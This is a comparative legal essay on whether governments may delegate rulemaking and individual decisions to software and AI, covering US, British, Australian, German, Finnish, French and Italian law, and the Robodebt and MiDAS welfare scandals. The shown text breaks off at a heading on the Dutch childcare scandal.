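In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue that none of this doctrine is a serious obstacle to letting machines make rules. They imagine the federal workplace-safety agency building a simulation. Programmers write several possible rules in advance, including the option of no rule. Machine learning then works out how simulated employers would respond to each one to maximize their profit, and the program selects the rule whose results best meet a goal the agency has set. In a fully automated version, the program would also issue the rule.

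Coglianese and Lehr suppose that Congress has authorised delegation to an AI system. A learning algorithm needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise. Courts have accepted "the public interest" as an intelligible principle, so a precise and measurable goal should easily qualify. They also think a machine is a less objectionable recipient of power than a coal company, because it has no business interests and officials choose its goal, list its options and can switch it off. They compare algorithms to measuring instruments, arguing that officials who use a thermometer to find the best temperature for storing fish have not delegated anything to it.

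They apply the same reasoning to an ordinary statute that gives power to "the Secretary". She may rely on an algorithm just as she relies on her aides, because she can overrule either.

The thermometer comparison is the weakest part because temperature doesn't depend on anyone's values, whereas choosing a safety rule means deciding how much money an avoided injury is worth. In *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, Cuéllar and Huq describe a system in which officials set a goal, such as reducing an epidemic as far as possible, and software keeps recalculating how to reach it. They conclude that the machine substantially displaces human judgement. The officials in that system set the goal but leave most of the hard choices open.

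The argument from objective functions works only if Congress chose the goal. In 2001 the Supreme Court rejected the idea that an agency can fix an overbroad statute by adopting its own limits, so a precise target set by the agency would not help. This objection rarely matters in practice because few statutes fail the test.

Technology and case law have also changed since 2017. Coglianese and Lehr relied on the fact that an algorithm could not write a regulation from scratch and had to choose from options that humans supplied. A language model can write one. The developer trains the model, and officials give it instructions in ordinary English instead of specifying its objective function. Coglianese and Lehr also expected courts to defer to an agency that read an ambiguous statute as allowing machine learning, but the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024. A court would now decide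 for itself whether Congress meant "the Secretary" to include software acting in her name.

Their constitutional conclusion has held up better than their confidence about ordinary statutes, which now looks too high. *Consumers' Research* left the intelligible-principle test as lenient as before and made an official's approval count for a great deal, even when the official gives it little thought. Other parts of administrative law may also cause more trouble than delegation does. Bell (2021) argues that because AI is opaque and finds correlations that make no intuitive sense, it threatens the principles that agencies should judge people individually by announced criteria, regulate rationally and submit to outside review. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese 2021) argues instead that responsible use of algorithms might serve expertise and democratic accountability better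 than current practice does.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, applies lessons from administrative law to delegating decisions to AI, particularly decisions about governing AI itself. Legislatures have long given power to agencies that know more than the legislatures do and may drift from their original goals. Caputo thinks people who delegate to AI face much the same problem and can borrow the solutions. On this view, they should delegate for limited purposes under a clear principle and reserve some matters, possibly including military use of autonomous AI, for humans or for close human supervision. They should also require reasons and public participation, so that people who cannot judge a result can at least check how the system reached it. For example, an AI system might propose the level of risk at which a company must test a new model thoroughly,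 and an accountable human would accept or reject it.

Caputo calls the framework preliminary, and the comparison is weakest where it relies on reasons. American agencies must give their true reasons for a decision, and courts can compare those reasons with the record. A language model can produce a fluent justification that has little to do with how it reached its output. Caputo suggests that techniques for inspecting a model's workings could eventually offer a stronger guarantee than courts get from human agencies. Until they do, courts will learn less by requiring reasons from a model than from an official.

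### AI-drafted rules in American agencies

Federal agencies have so far used AI mainly to draft rules, sort comments and find regulations to repeal, leaving the formal decision to officials. In July 2025 the press reported that a leaked presentation from DOGE, the cost-cutting body, proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. The AI would draft the documents and lawyers would edit them.

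Among publicly known efforts to write regulations with AI, the Department of Transportation's has gone furthest. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department had demonstrated Gemini to more than 100 staff the month before. The presenter told them it could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. One employee recalled that the sample proposal he had it produce lacked the text of the regulation. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should be ready for White House review within 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that was still unpublished.

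The plans came as experienced staff were leaving. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. But some of what it planned may be for show. Two administration technology officials doubted the department's claim to lead the government in this area, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

Other agencies have adopted narrower tools. The Treasury has reported one that identifies regulations for repeal and drafts documents, according to Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to classify public comments as supporting or opposing a proposed rule, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

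If the transportation secretary approves the final text, Gemini's contribution is advice, and the delegation rules are unlikely to invalidate the regulation. The larger risk is that a court will set it aside under the Administrative Procedure Act as "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency considered factors Congress did not want it to. Another article on Notice & Comment argues that common faults of language models, such as inventing facts and mishandling long documents, closely match the errors for which courts strike down rules.

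Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, would treat a language model like a diligent junior employee whose work a manager has to check. Agencies should produce no more AI text than their staff can properly review, and should avoid tasks where checking takes as long as doing the work. A lawyer can check that a rule is consistent with one named case, but checking it against every relevant precedent means doing the research again. Summaries of thousands of public comments may have the same problem, because the only sure way to find an omission is to read the comments. This advice is sensible but hard to reconcile with a 20-minute draft, especially in a department that has lost so many lawyers.

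No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a regulation is invalid because AI drafted it. Challengers first need to find out how an agency used AI, and the early lawsuits have sought that information. The legal group Student Defense (2025) sued the Department of Education in October 2025 over its alleged use of AI to review and answer public comments. Another legal group, Democracy Forward, sued four agencies for records about AI and deregulation. Congress might also require disclosure. Bills on AI in rulemaking were pending in May, according to *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen.

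Judge Colleen McMahon ruled against DOGE over about $100 million in federal grant cuts that it had made with ChatGPT's help. According to JBizNews, she criticised the use of AI without proper oversight and also held that DOGE had no authority to end funding that Congress had appropriated. On the second ground, the cuts would have been unlawful even if DOGE's staff had read every application themselves. DOGE did not have the power to make the cuts, so it could not delegate that power to an AI system.

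### Ministers and civil servants in Britain and Australia

British and Australian courts start from the maxim that a delegate may not delegate further. If Parliament gives a power to a particular body, that body must use the power itself unless the statute allows otherwise. In 1953, for instance, the English Court of Appeal held that a port manager could not suspend dockworkers, because the law gave disciplinary power to the local dock labour board, which could not hand it over.

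This rule would paralyse a ministry if applied strictly, since statutes give thousands of decisions to "the Secretary of State". The Carltona principle avoids the problem. During the Second World War, the British government requisitioned a food factory owned by a company called Carltona. A senior official had made the decision, and the company objected that the minister had never considered it. The Court of Appeal held in 1943 that the official's decision was the minister's own. Lord Greene reasoned that no minister could personally perform so many functions, and that Parliament could hold the minister to account for the official's decisions and for choosing an unsuitable official. In 1983, the High Court of Australia similarly upheld tax notices that an authorised officer had issued with a stamp of his superior's signature.

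Software can arguably take the official's place. Both of Lord Greene's reasons still apply, because a minister with a million decisions to make needs help from either clerks or computers, and she can answer to Parliament for both. The Carltona principle also attributes the official's decision to the minister, so the software would not need to be able to receive a legal power.

The arguments against applying the Carltona principle to computers are stronger. The principle attributes one person's decision to another, on the assumption that somebody considered the case. A civil servant can notice that a case is unusual and refer it upwards, can refuse an unlawful instruction, and can lose her job. In 1990 the House of Lords let immigration inspectors make deportation decisions for the home secretary, provided they were suitably senior and experienced. A court could perhaps accept test results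 in place of experience, but seniority has no obvious equivalent in software. Parliament has also expressly allowed computers to make certain social security decisions. That statute would have been largely unnecessary if Carltona already covered computers, though Parliament may have passed it only to remove doubt.

Courts can also find a decision too important for anyone but the minister to make. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the 1973 detention of the Irish republican Gerry Adams was unlawful because a junior minister had made an order that the law reserved for the secretary of state. Parliament later legislated to reverse the ruling's effect. The court's reasoning would certainly also rule out an order made by software.

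The Carltona principle mainly applies to ministers and their departments. An English council has to rely on the Local Government Act 1972, which lets it arrange for a committee, an officer or another council to carry out its functions. The list does not include software. A council can give its housing officer an AI system to help with decisions, but a fully automated decision on a homelessness application would need some other legal basis.

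Even a minister who may use software must not "fetter" her discretion by following a rule so rigidly that she no longer considers individual cases. In the 1960s the British government offered grants for industrial equipment but refused to pay for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords held in 1970 that the ministry could have such a rule as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say, and British Oxygen lost because the ministry had listened to it.

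If a program rejects every item below £25 and gives applicants no way to explain, the ministry is not listening to them. A language model can read a letter about gas cylinders and respond to it, so a court would have to decide whether processing an argument counts as considering it. The objection does not apply if the statute itself sets the £25 limit, because the ministry then has no discretion to fetter.

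Another case from 1970 may pose a greater legal risk to ministers who rely on AI. The housing minister had a policy of refusing permission to dig gravel on good farmland unless the agriculture minister agreed. The High Court quashed a refusal under this policy because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. A minister who always followed an AI system's recommendation would be open to the same objection, even if she signed every decision letter herself.

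## When is a decision made by a computer legally valid?

Even when a government may lawfully use software, the software's output can have no legal effect. Payments, debts and appeals usually depend on whether an authority has made a "decision", and judges defined that term with human officials in mind. An Australian tax dispute shows how serious the consequences can be.

### A letter nobody had read

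In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told Joseph Pintarich, a businessman who had filed several tax returns late, that he owed about A$1.16 million. Roughly A$335,000 of this was interest, which his accountant asked the office to cancel. Pintarich discussed the debt by phone with Ian Celantano, an official in Hobart, and asked him to put the terms in writing for his bank.

Celantano meant to collect the tax first and consider the interest later. He typed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter that he did not read before it went out. The letter offered to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, called this a "payout figure" and stated that it included interest. The sum was only slightly more than the tax alone. Pintarich's bank lent him money relying on the letter, and he paid on time. The office later told him that he still owed about A$345,000 in interest.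 In 2016 it cancelled part of the interest, but Pintarich argued that the letter had already cancelled it and that the office had no power to decide again.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges of the Federal Court of Australia agreed that the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt. Two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, still ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he could not cancel more than A$75,000. Nobody else had considered it either.

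The majority took this test from a 1999 immigration case, in which a tribunal member had signed his ruling shortly before a late submission arrived. Nobody doubted that the member had made up his mind, and the court only had to decide when his ruling became final. Moshinsky and Derrington saw no reason not to apply the same description of a decision to tax.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation of a human mental process might soon be "an artefact of the past", because government departments already relied on automated systems for decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the official's conduct was normal practice for the agency and whether outsiders would take the result for a decision. The letter passed that test because it came from an authorised tax official, whereas a tax demand from a dog catcher would not. Kerr compared the template to a typist who garbles a dictated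 letter that the official then signs without checking, and thought the official could not disown the letter in either case.

In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it saw too little prospect of success. A commentator for the Tax Institute (2018) complained that fine legal distinctions about what counts as a decision were practically no help in running a modern tax system.

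### How far the mental-process test reaches

The template in *Pintarich* was not designed to rule on requests to cancel interest, so the majority could reasonably find that nobody had ruled on the taxpayer's request. But taken literally, their test would mean that no fully automated process could make a decision, because no human considers the individual case. An agency could then disown a payment it regretted, and someone whose application a computer had refused might struggle to identify a decision that a court could review.

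A later court could avoid this, because the majority accepted that their description of a decision might not suit every legal issue. The court could find the necessary mental process in the officials who wrote the program's rules. That approach works better for a program with a few dozen written rules than for one that derived its rules from data.

Kerr's approach protects the public better, because people can read a letter but cannot inspect an official's thoughts. Its drawback is that software errors bind the agency more often, although an agency can sometimes remake a legally flawed decision. The case produced such a broad test because the tax office chose to argue only that there had been no decision, and not that the letter was a legally flawed decision.

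### Statutes that supply a decision-maker

A legislature can avoid the problem by providing that a computer's output counts as an official's decision. Australia had begun to do this before *Pintarich*. Kerr cited section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a computer program's decisions as those of a government agency.

In its March 2026 guidance, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells departments that they need express legislative authority whenever a system itself makes a decision under legislation. The usual clause provides that the system's decision is "taken to be made" by a named office-holder, though it can name the agency instead if the agency is a separate legal person. Because of this attribution, it does not matter that no human mental process produced the decision.

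However, the clause does not make the decision correct, and it needs careful wording. Under the statute in *Pintarich*, the Commissioner could cancel late-payment interest only if "satisfied" of certain things, such as that special circumstances made it fair and reasonable. If a clause attributed the final decision to the Commissioner but did not mention that the Commissioner was satisfied of these things, a taxpayer or a rival agency could argue that a legal condition was missing.

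Under Australian drafting guidance, departments may propose automating decisions that call for judgement, but they must first take advice from the Attorney-General's Department. The guidance's examples include deciding whether someone is a fit and proper person to hold a licence, has made reasonable efforts, or is acting in the public interest. Senate committees then examine whether the bill covers discretionary decisions and whether the system might apply preset criteria too inflexibly. Parliament may still pass the bill, so the limit is mostly political.

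Britain's main provision is older and simpler. Section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* allows an officer of the secretary of state, or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible", to make the secretary of state's decisions under a list of benefit laws. Where a contractor may make the decision, so may the contractor's computer. Parliament has added newer benefits to the list several times, including universal credit, the main payment for people on low incomes.

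Section 2 makes the officer responsible for the computer's operation but does not require her to look at any individual claim. It also does not distinguish between calculating a pension and judging whether someone is in need. That made little practical difference in 1998, because computers could do little more than calculate, but it matters more now that software can read a claimant's letter and respond to it.

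### Germany's two conditions

Germany adopted a narrower rule in 2017. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, as reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, a public authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation".

German law distinguishes discretion, which concerns the outcome, from a margin of appreciation, which concerns whether a condition is met. An authority has discretion when a statute provides that it "may" close a noisy bar. An examiner marking an essay has a margin of appreciation, because a court will not normally substitute its own mark.

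Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, a chapter of a comparative study, explain that the first condition leaves the choice of suitable procedures to the legislature rather than the administration. There are still few examples. Lawmakers have authorised fully automated notices for the public broadcasting fee and fully automated registration of motor vehicles.

German scholars have also debated the question raised in *Pintarich*. They traditionally regard an administrative act as a declaration of the authority's intent, and a machine acting alone has no intent. But Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer point out that German law already recognises acts without such a declaration. If an authority misses certain deadlines, for instance, its silence counts as approval. German lawyers also class a traffic light's signal as an administrative act. Section 35a settles the point by expressly recognising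 fully automated acts.

The rules are looser for tax and social welfare, which have their own procedural codes. Both codes allow full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. In tax, a return goes to an official if a confidential risk-management program flags it as unusual, if it is selected in a random check, or if the taxpayer asks for this in a special section of the form. Under the general Act, an authority that uses automation must still consider relevant facts that the person concerned provides and the automatic process would miss.

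If an authority automates a decision without a legal provision allowing it, most scholars consider the decision unlawful but not void. It therefore takes effect unless someone has it set aside, and a court may disregard the breach if it did not affect the outcome. Automating a discretionary decision is more serious because the authority has also failed to exercise its discretion, so the decision may be void. A German citizen can thus usually rely on an automated notice in her favour even if the authority broke the rules, whereas Pintarich could not rely on his letter.

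### Finland's rules and Sweden's short clause

Finnish agencies automated many tax and social insurance decisions before any general law covered the practice. *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* (Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen, 2025) describes how the parliamentary ombudsman and parliament's constitutional committee objected over concerns about the quality of administration, people's remedies and the liability of civil servants. Parliament responded by adding chapters to two statutes. The chapters came into force on 1 May 2023, and Finnish Customs and other agencies that already automated decisions had until 31 October 2024 to comply.

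The main condition is that nothing in the case requires case-specific consideration, or that an official has already assessed whatever does. The system must also follow processing rules that the authority drew up in advance. According to Mäntylä and colleagues, the government's explanation of the bill makes clear that only rule-based systems qualify, so a fully automated decision cannot come from machine learning, in which a system derives its own patterns from data. They contrast this with section 35a, which does not specify the technology.

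According to the English translation on Legislationline, the authority must tell people that it resolved their matter automatically and where they can find its formal decision to introduce the system. Someone who disagrees can demand a correction free of charge, and the authority may not resolve that demand automatically. The authority need not offer this option when the system simply approves a request that affects nobody else.

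Finland has in effect moved the human decision earlier. Officials consider the rules once, in writing, before the system applies them to thousands of people. Agencies can be more cautious than the statute requires. Finnish Customs, for example, does not automate sanctions. *Automated decision-making*, a page from Oikeusrekisterikeskus, the national legal register centre, explains that cases failing the conditions go to a human.

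Sweden legislated much less. Its Administration Act, in force since July 2018, allows an official to make a decision alone, several officials to make one jointly, or an authority to make one automatically. This answers the objection that a decision needs a human mind, but the clause does not specify which decisions are suitable for a machine.

### A parking permit and a hardship grant

Suppose Nora Keller applies to her town for a parking permit and a hardship grant. The permit costs €60 a year and goes to anyone who lives in the zone and has a car registered there. The town "may" pay a grant of up to €500 to a resident in serious hardship. Nora writes that her employer has cut her hours and her boiler has broken down. The town wants software to decide both applications without a human.

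**In Germany**, authorities already treat residents' permits as a mass procedure. The permit involves no discretion, but that satisfies only one of the two conditions. Most states that Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer discuss have copied section 35a, so a town there also needs a legal provision that allows the automation. Bavaria's 2022 digital law has neither restriction but requires regular checks of the algorithm and easy access to a human adviser.

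The word "may" gives the town discretion over the hardship grant, so section 35a rules out full automation. An exception applies when the facts leave only one lawful choice, which German lawyers call a reduction of discretion to zero. But it takes judgement to recognise that Nora's case is one of these in the first place. If the grant instead came under the social welfare code, the town would have to ask whether anything in her case called for an official to handle it. A letter about a broken boiler probably would.

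**In Finland**, the town could automate the permit once it had adopted its rules and formally introduced the system. It would tell Nora that a computer had approved her application. If the system refused her because it held an old address, she could have someone at the authority correct the refusal free of charge.

The grant needs case-specific consideration, so the software could not decide it alone. But an official could read Nora's letter, record that she was in serious hardship and leave the rest to the program, which would apply a fixed table and issue a grant of €350. Finnish law treats this as an automatic decision even though a human made the case-specific judgment. A German authority could do the same without relying on section 35a, because German law treats the decision as only partly automated.

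In Britain, section 2 of the 1998 Act covers neither application, because a town council is not the secretary of state. The council would need another legal basis even for the permit. A resident who received a permit would have no reason to complain, so the legal weakness might never come to court.

The position changes if Nora's universal credit has been cut as a penalty and she asks the national benefits department for a hardship payment. Section 2 lists the law that provides for these payments and makes no exception for decisions that require judgement. On that wording, a computer could decide her claim, although the department would still have to follow ordinary legal principles such as the rule against fettering discretion. British statute law therefore gives clearer authority for the harder decision than for the easier one. Parliament defined the permission by department and benefit,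 whereas Germany and Finland defined theirs mainly by the kind of decision.

### Limits from the French and Italian courts

Courts in France and Italy have accepted automated decisions, with conditions. In 2018 more than sixty French senators challenged a data protection bill that let the administration base some individual decisions solely on an algorithm. They argued that officials would give up their power to assess each case, and that a self-learning system might apply rules nobody had approved.

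The Constitutional Council upheld the provision in decision 2018-765 DC. It reasoned that the bill allowed algorithms only to apply rules and criteria that the administration had set in advance. The administration also had to disclose that it had used an algorithm and could not rely solely on one to answer an appeal. If it could not reveal how the algorithm worked without breaching a protected secret, it could not base a decision on the algorithm alone.

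The Council then added its own requirement that whoever is responsible for the system be able to explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled her case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the control and approval of the person responsible for it therefore cannot be the sole basis for a decision. Such an algorithm could still advise an official, although Mäntylä and colleagues note that commentators have read the rule as quite restrictive.

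The Italian cases began with a large recruitment of teachers under a 2015 school reform. The education ministry used an algorithm to match teachers with posts across the country. It assigned some teachers to posts far from home or in a type of school where they had never worked, although colleagues with lower scores received the posts they wanted. The ministry could not give a comprehensible reason for these assignments.

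*Italy* (Galetta and D'Ancona, 2026) reports that the regional administrative court in Rome took the view that no algorithm could provide the procedural guarantees required under Italian law. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, disagreed in April 2019. It saw good reasons to automate standardised procedures that rely on verifiable data and involve no discretion, and linked such automation to the constitutional duty to run the administration well. But it still ruled for the teachers, because nobody could understand how the algorithm had allocated the posts.

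In December 2019 the Council of State set out three conditions in another teacher case. The person affected must be able to understand the algorithm's logic, which includes access to its source code. A human must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it. The authority must prevent errors and discrimination. Galetta and D'Ancona trace these conditions partly to EU data protection law, whose rules on automated decisions raise the separate question of how much human review is enough.

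Italian legislators have since adopted the court's approach. The procurement code of 2023 tells authorities to automate the evaluation of bids where possible, but requires enough human involvement to control the result. If Alder, the road builder that lost despite the lowest price, had bid in Italy, it could have demanded to know how its quality score was calculated. A general AI law of September 2025 is stricter in tone. It allows public bodies to use AI only to support their work and leaves the person who takes the decision solely responsible for it.

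### When software can weigh reasons in prose

Lawmakers drew the line between rules and discretion partly because of what computers could do. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer observe that German authorities mainly use deterministic algorithms, which follow fixed steps and suit standardised decisions. Such a program can compare an address with a map, but it can make little use of Nora's letter about her boiler. A current language model can read the letter, compare it with the town's guidance and earlier grants, and write a page explaining why she should receive €350.

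If the only reason for the line had been that machines could not exercise discretion well, it would now be obsolete. Better software does not affect Section 35a, which depends on whether the law gives the authority a choice, not on how well a machine could make it. The German tax and social codes, however, could permit more automation without amendment, because fewer cases will need an official as software improves. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe this adaptability as a strength, but it also means that officials could automate much more than parliament had in mind when it voted.

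Finland's requirement of a rule-based system excludes a language model, even though someone might argue that the model gives each case specific consideration. The French rule is harder to apply, because a model whose parameters stay fixed while in use does not revise its own rules and so might fall outside the Constitutional Council's ban. The administration would still have to explain in detail how the model handled Nora's case, and the model's own account would be poor evidence of that. The same difficulty would arise in Italy, where a copy of the source code would reveal little about a system whose behaviour comes from training.

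A model's written reasoning would not satisfy the majority in *Pintarich* either. They looked for a conclusion by somebody who held the power to cancel interest, and a model holds no such power. An Australian statute could solve this by attributing the model's output to an official. The standard clause for doing this would cover a language model just as it covers a calculator.

Even a parking permit decision can require judgement, for example about whether a father "lives in the zone" if he spends half of each week there with his children. German law also has many vague conditions, such as a "prevailing public interest", that in theory have one correct answer. Courts review them in full, so they involve neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation, and the wording of section 35a allows their automation. Some scholars want to exclude them as too difficult for an algorithm, but Fraenkel-Haeberle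 and Langer find no support for this in the provision's drafting history.

So the German line depends more on how fully a court can correct a decision than on how difficult the decision is, which is a better justification for it than the limits of old software. A judge can correct a machine's misjudgment of a vague condition but has to let a poor discretionary choice stand if it is within the law, so someone who answers to the public should make that choice. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer make the related constitutional point that German democracy requires an unbroken chain of legitimacy from the people to every exercise of state power.

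Supporters of automation can reply that human decisions are often poor. An overworked official may give Nora's letter only a few minutes, and a colleague might decide it differently. A model would treat similar letters more consistently, which is a real advantage. But legislatures often grant discretion so that somebody can notice what the drafters of the rules did not foresee, and a model that misses something in one letter will probably miss it in hundreds.

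A legislature that wants the speed of automation has other ways to get it. It could replace "may" with "must" and define hardship by income and savings. The legislature would then have chosen the rules itself, and voters could judge that choice. If an authority wrote the same thresholds into internal guidance, the legal position would be less certain, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call this a borderline case in Germany. A legislature could also let software approve clear claims and send every proposed refusal to an official. Finland already treats approvals more leniently, but this split would work badly for a fixed budget, where each approval leaves less for the next applicant.

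### Australia's unfinished framework

Australia still has no general law on automated decisions. *Use of automated decision making by government*, a consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department, counted 46 Acts that authorise them. Some Acts only permit automated decisions, while others, such as a 2024 law on a register of text-message senders, add a fuller set of safeguards. The royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, had strongly criticised this piecemeal approach and recommended a consistent framework.

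Progress has been slow. The public consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In August 2025, the department said in *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) that it was still considering a framework. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that the government announced in July 2026 that the attorney-general would lead the framework's development. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the framework was one of five AI safety priorities, which also included workplace safety.

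On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent member of the Australian parliament, introduced her own bill for a mandatory framework for automated decision-making. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she complains that the framework still does not exist years after the royal commission recommended it. Bills from individual members rarely become law in Australia without government support, so hers is more likely to put pressure on the government than to pass.

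A smaller reform takes effect on 10 December 2026, when organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must begin describing their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to *Automated decision-making*, a guide by the law firm Corrs. The privacy regulator's issues paper, *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (May 2026), sought views on how the duty should work. The duty will help people find out that a computer was involved, but it does not give an agency legal authority to let the computer decide. An agency could describe its system accurately and still send notices that a court, following *Pintarich*, would not recognise as decisions.

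## What happened when welfare agencies automated their decisions?

Even when a statute allows computers to make decisions, those decisions must follow the correct rules. When Australia launched Robodebt in 2015 to recover welfare payments, its social security law already allowed officials to use computer programs for decisions. The scheme was still unlawful because it calculated people's incomes by a method the benefit rules did not permit. Courts and inquiries have examined Robodebt and comparable systems in Michigan, the Netherlands, Arkansas and Idaho closely enough to show what each one calculated, where it went wrong and what its victims got back.

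### Robodebt in Australia

Australian unemployment benefits depend on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's figures cover longer periods. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Robodebt divided the tax office's figure evenly across the period, a method called income averaging, and compared each fortnight's share with what the person had reported.

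Suppose Tom Reilly earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and then loses his job. For the next 13 fortnights he lives on benefit and truthfully reports that he earned nothing. The system divides his A$26,000 income for the year by 26 fortnights and treats him as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight he spent on benefit.

In a simplified version of the benefit, Tom would receive A$700 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar he earned above A$150. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce his payment by A$425. Over 13 fortnights, the department would claim that he owed A$5,525, although it had paid him the right amount. Averaging also understates his earnings in the months when he was working, but he received no benefit then, so nothing offsets the false debt.

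Income averaging gives the right answer only for people whose earnings hardly vary. It worked particularly badly for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide, as an expert who reported to the Royal Commission on the scheme explains in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation).

Tom would first get a letter asking him to explain the difference between the two figures. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so he might need payslips from an employer that had since closed. If he did not send enough information, the department would decide that he owed the money. It could then deduct the debt from his later benefits, take his tax refund or collect from his bank account.

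In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. A minute to ministers in February 2015 warned that the law would need to change. A few weeks later, officials drafted a cabinet proposal that said no legislation was required. The Royal Commission found that the proposal also falsely said the way the department assessed income would stay the same.

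Tribunals rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the government kept using it until November 2019. It then conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken, and the Federal Court declared the demand against her invalid. Because the government conceded and later settled, no court held a full trial on whether the scheme was lawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in 2023 that averaging, as the department used it, produced inaccurate results and broke the law. The Australian Attorney-General's *Questions without notice* quotes the commissioner's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

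According to the Federal Court of Australia, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The Conversation reports that the government agreed in a November 2020 settlement to repay that money and add A$112 million in interest.

The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$475 million in further compensation, and Justice Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

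Tom could take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss, because the department had collected an entirely false debt from him. He could instead claim his actual losses, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Relatives can claim if they became mentally ill after a death that a Robodebt materially contributed to. People whose debts the department calculated from income details they supplied get nothing, since those debts did not depend on averaging. The court expects the last individual payments by July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

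The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but the scheme cost more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency used similar arithmetic to accuse people of fraud. Its system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), cost $52 million, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024). Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS decided tens of thousands of fraud cases with no human involved.

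The most detailed account of MiDAS's design comes from claimants' allegations in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan summarised before any trial. The claimants alleged that MiDAS spread the wages an employer had reported for a quarter evenly over its weeks. If a claimant had reported no income in one of those weeks, the system flagged possible fraud and put a multiple-choice questionnaire in her online account. One question asked whether she had intentionally given false information to get benefits. The system found fraud if she chose the wrong answer or did not reply within ten days.

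Many people, including Teddy Broe, had stopped checking these accounts because they no longer received benefits. The agency decided in July 2014 that Broe had been ineligible, and its demand grew to more than $8,000. He had not seen its messages, and it rejected his appeal as late. The agency later changed its mind, but it had already taken his tax refunds, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022).

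Michigan charged a penalty of four times the disputed benefits on top of repayment, which made an error much more expensive than in Australia. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $2,100, about six weeks of benefits, would owe $10,500 before interest.

Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that reviewers reversed about 34,000 (85%) of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of another 22,589 in which an investigator had taken part. The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. An earlier state review of some of the cases had found that the system was wrong 93% of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That higher figure is still widely quoted.

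Claimants whose fraud findings were reversed may still have owed money. The state maintained that most of them had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. It had an obvious interest in presenting the errors that way, and its own earlier figures suggest a more basic fault. By May 2017, reviewers had reversed 6,872 findings in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of these, the agency had relied on wages averaged over a quarter, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

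Even without averaging, MiDAS could not have established fraud by comparing records, because fraud requires intent and a mismatch between two sets of records can show at most that somebody made a mistake. The questionnaire was supposed to supply the evidence of intent, but the system treated a failure to respond as an admission of fraud.

In an earlier lawsuit, Michigan agreed to stop collecting money under the automated system, and it passed a law forbidding fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified. In 2022 the state's supreme court held that claimants could seek damages for alleged violations of their constitutional rights. A judge approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

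### The Dutch childcare scandal

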